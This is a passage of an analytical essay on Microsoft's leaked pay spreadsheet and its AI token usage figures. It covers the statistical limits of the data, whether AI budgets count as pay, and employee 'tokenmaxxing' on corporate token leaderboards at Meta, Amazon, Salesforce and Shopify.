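Landymore writes that the $28,000 is "probably more than their salary". That is very likely right for the same 28 days. An employee with a base salary of $280,000 earns about $21,500 in that time, and only someone with a salary above $365,000 would earn $28,000. The comparison is much weaker over a full year, because nobody reported using $365,000 of AI. The employee reported only one 28-day window, and the highest of 350 entries probably reflects an unusually heavy month. A large one-off job, such as converting an old program to a new programming language, could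 account for most of the $28,000.

The yearly figure for the median, by contrast, may be too low. If AI use at Microsoft comes in bursts, multiplying the median by 13 understates a typical year. Suppose every employee uses $300 in twelve of the windows and $3,000 in the remaining one, when a big project is due, and that these heavy periods fall at different times. The median in any window is $300, which suggests $3,900 a year, but each employee uses $6,600.

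There is also no published median for base pay, raises, bonuses or stock, so the typical AI usage figure can be compared only with the top and bottom of each pay range. This shows the scale of the two amounts, but not what share of a typical respondent's pay their AI use would equal.

### Is AI spending a form of pay?

Listing AI spending in a pay spreadsheet can lead readers to count it as part of an employee's pay. Some people in the technology industry would partly agree. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has suggested as a benchmark that an engineer should use tokens worth about half their salary, and some people have proposed offering recruits an AI budget alongside salary, bonus and stock.

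The reasoning is plausible. An engineer choosing between two jobs with the same salary might prefer the one with the larger AI budget, because they could finish more work and learn to use better tools. Scientists comparing job offers consider laboratory equipment in much the same way. Employers may also have to choose between spending money on wages and spending it on tokens. TNW describes Microsoft as part of a wider pattern of large technology companies moving money from payroll into AI infrastructure, and a manager with $3,900 to spend on a level 59 engineer could in principle spend it on either a raise or a year of tokens.

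An employee cannot keep unused tokens, sell them or take them to another job, and has to use them for Microsoft's work. An employee who leaves loses unvested stock but can sell vested shares, whereas tokens never become the employee's property. Most people offered a choice between $3,900 in cash and $3,900 of tokens for their employer's projects would take the cash. The difference between what the tokens cost and how much cash the employee would give up for them is the part that isn't pay.

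Microsoft's autumn cut to the monthly AI allowance in its Cloud and AI division is hard to reconcile with the idea that the allowance was pay. If it had been, the cut to about $10,000 would have cost most employees there up to $90,000 a month, yet none of the accounts describes it as a pay cut. The largest August entry from that division, $15,000, would now be over the limit, but the employee who reported it would still have the same salary.

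The column records how much AI an employee used, rather than how much their budget allowed. Two people with the same budget could enter $20 and $15,000, so even someone who counts a generous budget as a benefit could not find its value in the column.

The best comparison may be with business travel. A salesperson can run up a large bill for flights and hotels in a month, and may enjoy some of the trips, but colleagues wouldn't count the bill as salary. Good AI tools can likewise make a job more attractive, and an employer can reasonably mention them to recruits, but the spending in the column is still a cost of doing the work. Business Insider found no clear link in the spreadsheet between AI use and rewards, so the spending doesn't appear to have raised respondents' pay indirectly either.

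Huang's benchmark is more useful for showing how far Microsoft's reported use is from what some AI executives want. Half of a $111,000 salary is about $4,260 every 28 days, which is 14 times the median AI usage figure and more than four times the median in CoreAI. For an engineer at level 67, the benchmark is about $10,700 every 28 days, slightly more than the highest entry in Security. Usage of $300 every 28 days would meet the benchmark only for someone with a salary of about $7,800.

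The entries that produced headlines about runaway spending would be close to normal by Huang's standard. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so Huang has a commercial reason to want heavy use. His benchmark also fits his expectation, reported by Fortune (2026), that 100 AI agents will one day work alongside every Nvidia employee. Someone supervising 100 agents could easily use tokens worth half their salary. The median respondent at Microsoft in August worked very differently, with usage equivalent to four agent sessions a day.

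A benchmark in dollars also becomes harder to meet as AI gets cheaper. Anthropic's newer model cut the cost of the example session by 44%, so an engineer who did the same work with it would have moved further from Huang's target and would have to find more for the agents to do to stay on target. Fortune cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies' costs will rise even as tokens get cheaper, partly because AI providers will not pass on all of their savings.

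### What 350 entries can support

The precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many people are in it, and hardly at all on the size of the population. Several outlets are therefore wrong to treat the respondents' small share of Microsoft's workforce, 0.16%, as the main weakness of the data. If Microsoft had drawn 350 names at random and obtained an accurate number from each, the true median would very probably lie between the 157th and 194th entries in order of size. That range is fairly narrow, and would be almost as narrow for a company ten times as large.

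Even then, the division medians would be much less precise. Seven divisions share at most 350 entries, an average of no more than 50 each, and no outlet reports how many came from each. With 50 random entries, the band runs from about the 18th to the 32nd entry. The gap between CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions is large enough to be believable. The gaps between Security and Microsoft AI ($526 and $490) or between Experiences and Devices and Azure ($250 and $241) could easily disappear with a few more entries.

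Self-selection undermines the data. The entries come only from US employees who knew about an unofficial spreadsheet, wanted to share their pay, had access to a tool in early testing and chose to copy a number from it. Each of those steps could have selected people whose AI use is unusual. Because the entries are anonymous, nobody can ask the person who entered $28,000 whether the figure was right.

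There are equally good reasons to suspect that the median is too high or too low. It may be too high because enthusiasts like to show off, engineers may have been more likely than salespeople to try an early tool, and someone who saw $3 on the screen may not have thought it worth entering. On the other hand, Parikh's email in early August gave heavy users a reason to leave the column blank, even in an anonymous document. July and August are also holiday months, and the tracking tool may miss some products.

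About 250 people entered their pay but no AI usage figure. The median for the full 600 would be roughly the 50th lowest of the 350 reported amounts if all of them had used no AI, and roughly the 50th highest if all of them had used more than everyone who answered. Neither extreme is likely, but the amounts at the two ends run from a few dollars to many thousands, so the true median even for the people in the spreadsheet could be well below or well above $300.

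Microsoft's internal guidelines described many engineers as spending from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand a month, as TNW also reported, and $300 is near the bottom of that range. Heavy users might not have filled in the column, but it is equally possible that the spreadsheet includes many people who are not engineers, or that use fell after the budget targets took effect in July. The projected $1 billion a year for Anthropic's models, about $370 a month per employee, is also inconclusive because it is a mean, which a small number of very heavy users could produce even if most employees used far less than $300 a month.

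The pay columns may be biased differently from the AI column. Employees with unusually good or bad pay results have more reason to take part, but no particular reason to use AI heavily or lightly. The 250 people who left the AI column blank may also differ in pay from the 350 who filled it in. Comparing the $300 median with the pay ranges therefore means comparing two overlapping groups of volunteers, and correcting for one group's bias would not correct for the other's.

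## Whether heavier AI use went with better rewards

Business Insider compared the AI usage figures in the pay spreadsheet with the bonus ratings, merit raises and promotions from the annual review, and found no meaningful link between heavier AI use and any of them. TNW, Eastmoney and InternetUA repeat this finding for all three outcomes. None of these outlets gives a correlation coefficient, explains the method or mentions a test of base pay or stock awards, so their readers can't tell how strong a link Business Insider would have called meaningful.

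A test of base pay would have added little, because base pay depends mainly on level and location. The lack of a test of stock awards is more serious, because stock is the largest reward for many senior employees. Until April 2026, managers had to tie stock awards to the cash bonus, so a test of bonuses would also have provided some evidence about stock. Managers can now give two employees the same bonus rating and very different stock awards.

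TNW concluded that heavy AI use at Microsoft does not lead to better pay, which is a stronger claim than Business Insider's. Finding no link in a few hundred volunteers' entries is weak evidence that none exists, and it is weaker still if those entries could have revealed only a large link.

### What 350 entries can miss

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Even if AI use and bonus ratings were completely unrelated across Microsoft, a sample of 350 people would rarely give exactly 0. The typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is approximately:

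1 / √(350 − 3) = 0.054

By convention, researchers call a correlation statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 0.105. A true correlation of exactly that size would fall short of the threshold half the time, because chance is as likely to push the result down as up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a link, the true correlation must be larger:

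(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.054 = 0.15

The same method gives the chance of missing weaker and stronger links:

| True correlation | Chance that 350 entries miss it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.10 | 54% |
| 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 3% |

So the spreadsheet would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.20, but would miss one of 0.10 more often than not. Both estimates assume a random sample and accurate entries, and the spreadsheet has neither. Self-selection could also hide a real link. If light users took part mainly when they had a good result to share, the light users in the spreadsheet would be better rewarded than light users in general.

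Even a correlation of 0.10 can correspond to hundreds of dollars a year. Suppose bonus ratings have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 30 percentage points, and a 100% rating pays $30,000. An employee whose AI use is one standard deviation above average, which puts them ahead of about 84% of their colleagues, would expect a rating 3 points above average, worth an extra $900 a year. Most employees would want to know about a difference that size, but few could notice it by comparing results with friends.

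The correlation method also matters because the top entries are so large. The usual (Pearson) correlation, calculated on dollar amounts, gives the most weight to people furthest from the mean. If the mean were $700, and the entries other than the four highest published ones were typically about $800 from it, the $28,000 entry would account for half the variation in AI use, and the top four together would account for 85%. The result would then depend mostly on those four people's rewards. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the entries, but it isn't clear which kind Business Insider used.

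Promotion is harder to test because most people aren't promoted in a given year. If a tenth of the 350 were, and the group were split into heavier-using and lighter-using halves of 175 each, the promotion rates would have to be about 9 percentage points apart, such as 14.5% and 5.5%, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Heavier users could therefore have been promoted twice as often as lighter users without the spreadsheet reliably showing it.

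### Little room in the raises

A manager who wanted to reward an engineer's skill with AI would have had little room to do it through the merit raise, and more through the bonus or stock. TNW put the highest merit raise at 3.5%, and People Matters reported that raises at level 67 ranged only from 0.5% to 1%. On a salary of $280,000, the difference between a 0.5% raise and a 1% raise is $1,400.

If a manager has almost no money to distribute, an employee's level, or their position within that level's pay range, may explain more of their raise than anything they did that year. That could weaken a correlation between raises and AI use. The narrow range of raises would not weaken it by itself, because the correlation would be the same if every raise were ten times larger.

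Level can also distort the comparison. If level 67 employees received smaller percentage raises than junior colleagues, as these ranges suggest, and used more AI, heavy users as a group would have smaller raises. That would be true even if Microsoft gave heavier users slightly larger raises at every level.

### How divisions can hide or create a link

Divisions cause the same problem, because they differ in both AI use and pay. The table below is an invented example in which engineering has 80 heavy and 20 light AI users, and sales has 20 heavy and 80 light. The percentages are average bonus ratings.

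| Invented example | Engineering, heavy | Engineering, light | Sales, heavy | Sales, light | All heavy users | All light users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling hides a link | 100% | 94% | 110% | 104% | 102% | 102% |
| Pooling creates a link | 110% | 110% | 100% | 100% | 108% | 102% |

In the top row, heavy users do 6 points better than light users in both divisions. But sales had a better year than engineering, and most light users work in sales, so the advantage disappears when the two divisions are combined. In the bottom row, AI use makes no difference within either division, yet heavy users appear to do 6 points better overall because most of them work in the division with higher ratings.

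The solution is to compare each employee with others in the same division, ideally at the same level, and then combine the results. Business Insider may have done this, but none of the three accounts mentions it. Analysing each division separately would not work. With 50 entries, a correlation would have to be about 0.39 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and several divisions may have had fewer than 50.

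This may affect the stock comparison more than the bonus comparison. If Microsoft gives every division about the same average bonus rating, an employee's division can't distort the bonus comparison much. But TNW found that the main pay gap between AI staff and everyone else was in stock. A simple comparison of AI use with stock awards might well have found a positive link, but that link could have come entirely from which divisions the heavy users worked in.

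### August use and a reward year that ended in June

The AI usage figures date from July and August 2026, after the review year had ended in June. The finding is evidence about how Microsoft rewards AI use only if an employee's August figure approximates their use during that review year.

It is probably a poor substitute, because the withdrawal of Claude Code, the division budget targets and the cheaper default model all came between the end of June and early August.

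People probably didn't all cut their spending by the same proportion after these changes, so the heaviest users may not have stayed the heaviest. An engineer who had used $2,000 a month of Claude Code had to change tools and had an obvious expense to reduce, while a salesperson who used $20 of AI could carry on as before. Some of the heaviest users in the spring could have been spending an ordinary amount by August.

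A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correlation between rewards and AI use over the whole review year was 0.20, which 350 entries would almost certainly reveal. Suppose also that the correlation between that year's use and the August figure was 0.50. If the August figure had no other connection with rewards, its correlation with them would be:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

A test on the spreadsheet's data would miss a correlation of that size 54% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 780 entries, more than the whole spreadsheet had, including people who left the AI column blank.

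The rewards may also have affected AI use. Someone who received a disappointing result in mid-August and filled in the column two weeks later would have included some spending from after the result. They might have started using more AI to improve their next review, or stopped making the effort to use it. Either reaction would create a link between rewards and AI use unrelated to how managers judged the previous year.

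A better comparison would use spending from the review year. GitHub billed by premium requests for most of that year, so Microsoft may not have comparable dollar amounts. The 2027 spreadsheet could help if employees entered their AI use for the whole year. The entries are anonymous, so no one will be able to match people's August 2026 figures with their 2027 rewards.

### The 2025 memo

In June 2025, days before the review year began, Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's developer division, told managers in an email that using AI was "no longer optional" and compared it with collaboration and effective communication. Business Insider obtained the email. According to HR Grapevine (2025), she told managers to include AI use in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact".

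News accounts differed on what managers were supposed to judge. Davis (2025) wrote in *No Longer Optional* that Liuson wanted reviews to include the time employees spent using AI tools. Carey (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage* that the standard was how effectively employees used the tools. The difference matters because an employee can spend hours with AI and accomplish little. Liuson's quoted words fit Carey's version better. In them, she treats AI use as part of a general judgment of performance and impact, and mentions neither hours nor dollars.

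HR Grapevine also reported that Microsoft was considering a formal measure of AI use for reviews in the next financial year, which ended in June 2026. Such a measure could have affected the rewards in the spreadsheet, but none of these accounts shows that Microsoft adopted one. A manager following Liuson's email could have taken AI use into account without looking at a number.

Her instruction also covered only one division, so pooling all the spreadsheet's respondents is a poor way to look for its effects. Suppose 50 of the 350 respondents worked under managers who rewarded AI use, and the correlation between use and bonus ratings was 0.30 among them and zero among everyone else. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the correlation for all 350 would be only about 0.04, and Business Insider would have missed it almost nine times in ten. An analysis of just the 50 would have found the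 link slightly more than half the time.

### A reduced stock award

The most direct evidence that AI use can affect rewards is a memo explaining why Microsoft reduced one employee's stock award, which The New York Times reported on in November 2026. Part of the reason was that the employee had not consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. This account comes from *Speed at all costs* (Niiranen, 2026), a web page about working conditions at Microsoft that Jukka Niiranen had Anthropic's Claude write. The page carries a warning that automated research can be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the memo or the newspaper's report.

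If accurate, the case is compatible with Business Insider's finding, because the penalty affected stock, which the published accounts of the finding don't cover. If the April 2026 rules applied to the stock award, the manager could have reduced it without lowering the bonus rating. The employee could then have entered an ordinary rating and raise in the spreadsheet, and a test of those two columns would have found nothing unusual.

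Low spending in itself also wasn't the reason for the reduction. Experimenting with AI can be very cheap. At GitHub's November prices, the example agent session described earlier costs $0.21 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so an engineer could try twenty uses for about $4. Someone who did that and told their manager what they had learned would have shown more willingness to experiment than a colleague who spent $400 repeating one familiar task.

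A penalty for using too little AI would also be hard to find with a correlation, because it would affect only the people who used AI least. Suppose managers cut the bonus ratings of the lowest 5% of AI users by 30 percentage points, and AI use made no difference to anyone else. If the other ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the rank correlation across all 350 people would be about 0.08, and a test for correlation would miss the penalty about two times in three. It would be even harder to detect if people who had barely used AI left the column blank.

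Comparing the lowest users with everyone else would be more informative. If managers expect some AI use but don't care how much, rewards would jump near zero spending and then stay flat, whereas they would keep rising if managers reward every additional dollar.

### Building AI, using AI and spending on AI

Much of the confusion about the finding comes from treating three claims as one: that Microsoft pays people more for working on AI products, that it expects employees to use AI, and that it rewards them for spending more on AI.

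Some evidence suggests that working on AI products pays more. Windows Central reported from the 2024 spreadsheet that software engineers in Microsoft's AI organization earned about $120,000 a year more on average than those in Azure. The AI group may have had more senior engineers, though, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the work itself. The 2026 maximums were higher in Azure than in Microsoft AI, but they don't settle the question either. Competition for people who can build AI systems could plausibly create a premium, but it would apply even to a researcher who trained models all day and hardly used a coding agent.

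The evidence that Microsoft expects employees to use AI is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. After Liuson's email, the pressure continued into the autumn of 2026. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reports that in November, Microsoft workers published an open letter objecting to "enforced adoption of AI tools", which they said was making their morale, work and products worse. The letter doesn't establish how widely managers enforced AI use, but it suggests that some employees didn't feel free to ignore the tools.

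Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*, quoted the chief executive as saying he could not claim that every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" on AI. Nadella told employees who felt professionally stuck in their team that they could "vote with [their] feet". In October the company had offered about 60,000 people money to leave, although it expected fewer than 3,000 to accept.

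This suggests that not adapting to AI could have consequences that the spreadsheet doesn't record, though none of it is guidance on performance reviews, and no later company-wide rule giving AI use a fixed weight in reviews appears to have become public. An employee who leaves because they dislike the new way of working won't be there to enter a low bonus rating the following August, so the data will miss any connection between their AI use and how Microsoft treated them.

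The claim that Microsoft rewards people for spending more on AI has the least support. Business Insider's finding doesn't support it, and Parikh asked in an August email for more impact per token, which is a reason not to reward spending for its own sake. Liuson's email and the reduced stock award concern whether and how someone works with AI, and neither, as reported, involves a dollar amount of AI use.

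Even a clear positive correlation would not have shown that Microsoft rewards AI spending itself. Nadella has held up the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office programs, as a model for the company. The team's 11 developers direct AI agents that do most of the work, so their AI usage figures are probably high. If they also receive excellent bonuses, they would strengthen the correlation, but Microsoft could be paying them for the product. An engineer elsewhere could raise their own figure in the AI column without producing anything more, by running a $10 session with GPT-6 Astra when a $4 session with GPT-5.6 Sol would be enough.

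## How employees behave when their AI use is displayed

Since January 2026, Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard that lists the employees who use the most tokens. Gergely Orosz wrote in *The Pulse*, his newsletter for software engineers, that it was meant to encourage people to use and experiment with AI models. By April, some "distinguished" engineers were among the top five in the company, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Vice-presidents were in the top 10 and top 20, despite spending most of the day in meetings.

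These rankings may be genuine, because an agent can keep working while its owner is in a meeting. But a junior employee who sees senior people near the top may well conclude that those people value heavy use.

One Microsoft software engineer told Orosz, "I'm not ashamed to say I need to do tokenmaxxing", meaning deliberately inflating their token use. They were fairly new, worried about their job, and knew that internal dashboards tracked each person's token use and share of AI-written code. They wanted to keep colleagues from thinking they used too little AI, not to reach the leaderboard.

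The engineer used AI to answer questions covered in the internal documentation, which took ten times longer than reading it. They had the AI prototype features they never intended to build, then threw the prototypes away. They also used an agent by default, even for work they knew they could do much faster by hand, and the agent failed.

Employees can easily inflate their AI usage figures. An engineer whose real work costs $150 every 28 days could reach the spreadsheet's $300 median with 15 throwaway sessions at $10 each, less than one per working day. Employees' motives for inflating their use also affect how to interpret Business Insider's finding on rewards. If people who expect a poor review do it, some heavy users will have weak results, which could hide a benefit other employees gained from using AI well.

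### Three kinds of visibility

Microsoft's tracking tool, leaderboard and pay spreadsheet all display AI use, but to different people:

| Kind of visibility | Microsoft example | Who sees the figure | What an employee gains by inflating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private figure | Tracking tool | The employee, and possibly managers | Nothing, unless managers look |
| Ranking | Token leaderboard | Colleagues and managers, with names | Status, or a reputation as a keen AI user |
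| Self-published figure | Pay spreadsheet | Colleagues, without names | Very little |

If employees believe their managers can see a private figure, it affects their behavior much as a ranking does. The engineer who spoke to Orosz was worried about dashboards in general, and would have been even without a leaderboard. Ynetnews reported that Microsoft's Copilot dashboards began as a way to track adoption but came to resemble a leaderboard for some employees.

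The spreadsheet is anonymous, so the person who entered $28,000 gained no reputation from it. Anyone who wanted to exaggerate could type a larger number, whereas inflating a leaderboard position costs Microsoft money. The spreadsheet can still influence its readers. An engineer in CoreAI who uses $200 of AI a month could learn that half of the colleagues who answered had reported more than $975, and might decide to use more.

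### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard on the company's intranet and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees but listed only the top 250. Employees could earn titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 108,000 per second, which is possible only with many agents.

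All employees together used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Orosz estimated that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and thought it could still cost $100 million or more after discounts.

The $900 million figure is probably too high, even at list prices. It works out to about $15 per million tokens, while Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million. Most of what an agent processes is cached text, which is cheaper still. At GitHub's November prices, 60.2 trillion tokens in the same mix as the earlier example session would cost about $55 million with GPT-5.6 Sol and $138 million with GPT-6 Astra. Orosz's lower figure is therefore plausible without any discount. These estimates assume that the leaderboard counted cached tokens, as the title "Cache Wizard" suggests.

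Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts. They also suspected that careless use of AI-generated code had caused some outages. Some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its own coding model.

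Fear as well as competition motivated employees at Meta. AI Engineer's *Software Engineering + AI* (2026), the record of a conference talk with Orosz, includes what Meta managers had told him about performance evaluations. Token use was one of many data points, along with an employee's impact, code changes and reviews of colleagues' code. Orosz said managers could use it to support an opinion they already held. They could say that an employee with low impact and few tokens was "not even trying", and that one with high impact and many tokens was innovating. An employee worried about their impact can raise their token count in an afternoon, but improving their impact takes longer.

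Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, and added, "Keep doing it. No limit." But in an April memo quoted by The State of AI, he wrote that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them".

The leaderboard closed two days after The Information reported on it. According to the closing notice, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken the leaderboard down without being asked. Orosz suspected that Meta had recognised the waste. Meta still had a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and Orosz said tokenmaxxing continued because employees thought someone might still be counting their usage.

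### Salesforce and Amazon

Salesforce expected its engineers to spend a minimum amount on AI tools each month. According to Orosz, a widget on their Macs showed their own spending, updated every 15 minutes, beside that minimum. In April the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could look up any colleague's spending in a separate tool. Salesforce also had monthly maximums of $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some engineering groups had recently removed them.

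Some engineers used up tokens by asking AI to build things unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up their colleagues' totals and aimed to spend slightly more than average. If everyone aimed for 5% above last month's average, the average would rise by about 80% in a year, even if nobody's work changed.

Amazon set a target of having more than 80% of its developers use AI each week, according to Analytics Insight's *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’*. A developer can meet that target with one prompt a week, so it gives them little reason to waste tokens. A ranking gives them more reason, because they can overtake others by using more. A group of Amazon employees built a ranking called KiroRank, which tracked the use of tools including the company's coding assistant, Kiro, and awarded internal badges.

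Some employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers watched it anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they were not using AI enough. *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026) adds that management said this in a performance review, and that the employee found maximizing their use "the most fun I've had at work".

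Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI or treat use as a performance metric. That is hard to reconcile with the employee's account, although one manager may have ignored the policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon shut down KiroRank on May 29. The internal announcement said the project had achieved its goal of raising awareness, but some employees suspected that Amazon wanted to stop encouraging waste. One worker said many comments on the announcement asked for the leaderboard to return.

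Fortune reported that Uber ranked teams by their AI use before it used up its AI budget and capped each employee's spending. A team ranking does not show who uses AI least, although colleagues may still press that person to use it more.

### How Shopify changed its leaderboard

In 2025, Shopify built the first token leaderboard that Orosz knew of. Shopify kept it, but Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, told Orosz that the company had renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition for the top places. Employees' AI spending also appears on their internal profiles, so their use is still visible by name.

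If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access immediately, and they can renew it if they meant to spend that much. Thawar said the cutoff had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. He also asks the biggest spenders what they are building, and Orosz thinks that conversation would embarrass anyone who had been wasting tokens.

Thawar has also found it more useful to look at employees' cost per token than at their total spending, because people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing interesting, in-depth work. But if employees knew that managers admired a high cost per token, they could choose the most expensive model for everything.

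Shopify's case is the most encouraging, but the account comes from the executive responsible for the system, while the stories from Microsoft and Salesforce come from engineers whose employers were measuring their AI use. A Shopify engineer might describe the dashboard differently.

### The case for displaying AI use

Supporters of these displays were responding to a real problem. In late 2025, an executive at a Dutch online retailer complained to Orosz that engineers had subscriptions to AI tools but rarely used them. The engineers had some reason not to, since the tools were then only mildly useful on large existing programs, but people who have given up on a tool may not notice when it improves. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's incentive was unhealthy.

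According to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*, companies hoped that employees who experimented a lot would become skilled more quickly, and that with thousands of them experimenting, some would discover valuable uses the company could adopt. A ranking helps if it shows people which colleagues to learn from.

Displaying AI use can also reveal expensive mistakes. Orosz spoke to people at 15 companies for a later issue of his newsletter. The founder of one, an infrastructure company with about 700 employees, told him that an employee had spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching error. The company caught the error, and the employee corrected it. If caching failed completely in the $4 session with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would cost about $18, because GitHub would charge the full input price for the whole history at every step. The answers would look the same, so the engineer might not notice without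 a cost figure.

Employees can also learn from a spending figure how expensive their choices are. An executive at a finance company told Orosz that many developers defaulted to the most expensive models without realising how little they gained, and used up their budgets almost immediately.

Neither of these last two benefits requires a ranking. An employee can notice a broken cache or an expensive model from a private figure, and an automatic alert can help. To spread good practice, colleagues need to know who the heavy users are, but they can't tell from the total whether $5,000 went on an excellent method or a caching error, so someone still has to ask, as Thawar does.

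Some managers remain enthusiastic about rankings. A healthcare company with about 500 employees had a monthly spending leaderboard and wanted its developers to spend more. A senior engineering manager told Orosz that one engineer had spent $1,400 in a day on a single session, and that the same team was coping with traffic that grew more than tenfold in a year. This suggests the tools were worth paying for, but it is weaker evidence for the leaderboard, since the team might have used them just as well without one.

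### The comparison with lines of code

Critics compare token counts with lines of code, which some companies once used to measure programmers' productivity. Programmers could raise their numbers by writing repetitive or throwaway code, while the best programmers might solve a hard problem with very little code. Orosz recalled that early productivity tools such as Velocity and Pluralsight Flow counted lines of code and proposed changes, and that engineers at companies using these tools optimized those numbers.

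In some ways, tokens are an even worse measure than lines of code. Lines of code are part of what a programmer produces, and a colleague reviewing them may object to padding. An engineer can use thousands of tokens on a prototype and delete it before anyone else sees it. Wasted tokens also cost the employer money immediately. But AI tools can keep a record of prompts, so a manager who reads them can find out what the tokens were for.

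Very low totals are more informative than high ones. A developer who used no tokens for a month has probably not tried the tools, so a modest threshold such as Amazon's weekly target can measure adoption reasonably well. Above that threshold, a higher total could reflect waste as easily as useful work.

### How common is gaming?

The accounts from Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Amazon describe similar tricks, and some come from people who admitted using them. They are good evidence that employees inflate their AI use and of how they do it, but they don't show how many do.

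Many people at large companies messaged Orosz after he posted about tokenmaxxing on social media. People with an absurd story are more likely to write to him than people who use AI normally, and he acknowledged that his conversations did not represent all of Meta. Much of the other coverage repeats a few original reports by The Information, the Financial Times and 404 Media.

Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) report in *TokenBudgeting* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the stories about Meta and Uber were overstated, and came from poor incentives and lax oversight that it did not find elsewhere. At many of the companies, most employees spent far less than their limits. This evidence is broader than a handful of engineers' accounts, but managers may not know about gaming, and employees may not admit to it. SemiAnalysis also sells research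 on AI spending to investors, and *TokenBudgeting* argues that this spending will keep growing.

The same article describes employees at companies with spending limits who tried to save tokens, the reverse of tokenmaxxing. They drafted ideas in Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat, which did not count toward their budget, before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Microsoft employees could do the same, and if the tracking tool leaves out that chat, their AI usage figures would fall even if they used AI just as much.

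Readers can't tell from company totals how much use is waste either. Meta's count rose from 60.2 trillion to 73.7 trillion tokens before the leaderboard closed, according to The State of AI. A sharp fall afterwards would have roughly indicated how much the competition had added, but Meta does not appear to have published a comparable total for the following month.

### From rankings to budgets

In April, Orosz predicted that tokenmaxxing would probably be a very short-lived trend because it was so wasteful. By July, companies that had treated high token use as a sign of a good employee were looking for ways to reduce it, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

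According to 卜, in *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！*, Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which is meant to show whether engineers regularly use AI to produce useful code. It should be harder to inflate than a token count, since a discarded prototype presumably wouldn't count, but engineers might still inflate it by splitting their work into smaller deployments. In October, Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) still used KiroRank as a warning to other employers.

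Meta told about 6,000 employees in June that it was building a system to track AI use and spending in real time, set limits and send alerts about spikes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). 张 reported in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* that Meta planned to introduce formal token budgets in 2027. In September, WIRED reported that Meta had eased off tokenmaxxing. ClawBeat's *Meta Pushes Its New AI Agent on Employees* (2026), an automated summary of that story, says the company also dropped performance incentives tied to the use of its new AI agent, but this needs better confirmation.

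These changes made employees' AI use less visible to colleagues at Meta and Amazon, but gave Meta's managers a more detailed view of it. In the spring, an engineer had reason to fear being among the lightest users, but under a budget the heaviest users are more likely to have to explain themselves. Employees who want to avoid attention now have reason to stay near the middle, and a spreadsheet of colleagues' figures can help them find it.

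The most detailed public accounts of the displays at Salesforce and Shopify date from April, so both companies may have changed them since. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether its leaderboard is still running. If it is, engineers can still get onto it by using AI heavily, despite Parikh's August email and their division's token budget target.

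## What studies show about AI spending, output and visible rankings

Leaderboards and minimum spending targets are based on the assumption that engineers who use more AI get more done. The most direct test of this comes from JetBrains, a programming-tools company of about 2,600 people. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens used by 404 JetBrains engineers with the commits (saved bundles of related code changes) they made over the five weeks from June 29 to August 2, 2026. Those weeks overlap with the period behind many of the AI usage figures in Microsoft's pay spreadsheet. JetBrains had set no spending target, so its engineers had little reason to inflate their use.

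Engineers who used twice as many tokens as a colleague made about 8% more commits. In weeks when an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits than usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 25%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Some of the researchers work for JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, but any resulting bias would be toward a stronger link than the one they found.

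### Output rises much more slowly than spending

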